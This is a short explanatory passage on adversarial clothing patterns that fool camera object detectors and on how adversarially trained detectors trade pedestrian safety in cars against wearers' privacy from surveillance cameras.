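### Safer roads and weaker privacy clothing

Li and colleagues give autonomous driving and video surveillance as reasons to harden detectors, and the same training works for both. They have published their code, so camera makers can use it as easily as carmakers. Their trained Faster R-CNN also resisted the repeating texture by Hu and colleagues much better, although it had not been trained on that texture. Simon Weckert used the software for that texture to generate the pattern on his Berlin shirt, so similar training might make his shirt less effective too.

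Hardening a detector affects a shopper's shirt more than a determined attacker's, because the attacker can compute a new pattern for the hardened detector, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues did. A shirt bought last year keeps its old pattern, and their result of 5% missed frames suggests that a hardened detector would usually see the wearer. That protects her in front of a car, but it also means that a hardened police camera would usually detect her, which she bought the shirt to avoid.

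Carmakers can avoid part of this conflict by adding a radar or LiDAR that can trigger the brakes on its own. This would protect people in patterned clothing without making wall-mounted cameras better at detecting them. However, it costs more than retraining a detector, and the carmaker would have to keep it from braking for bins and railings.
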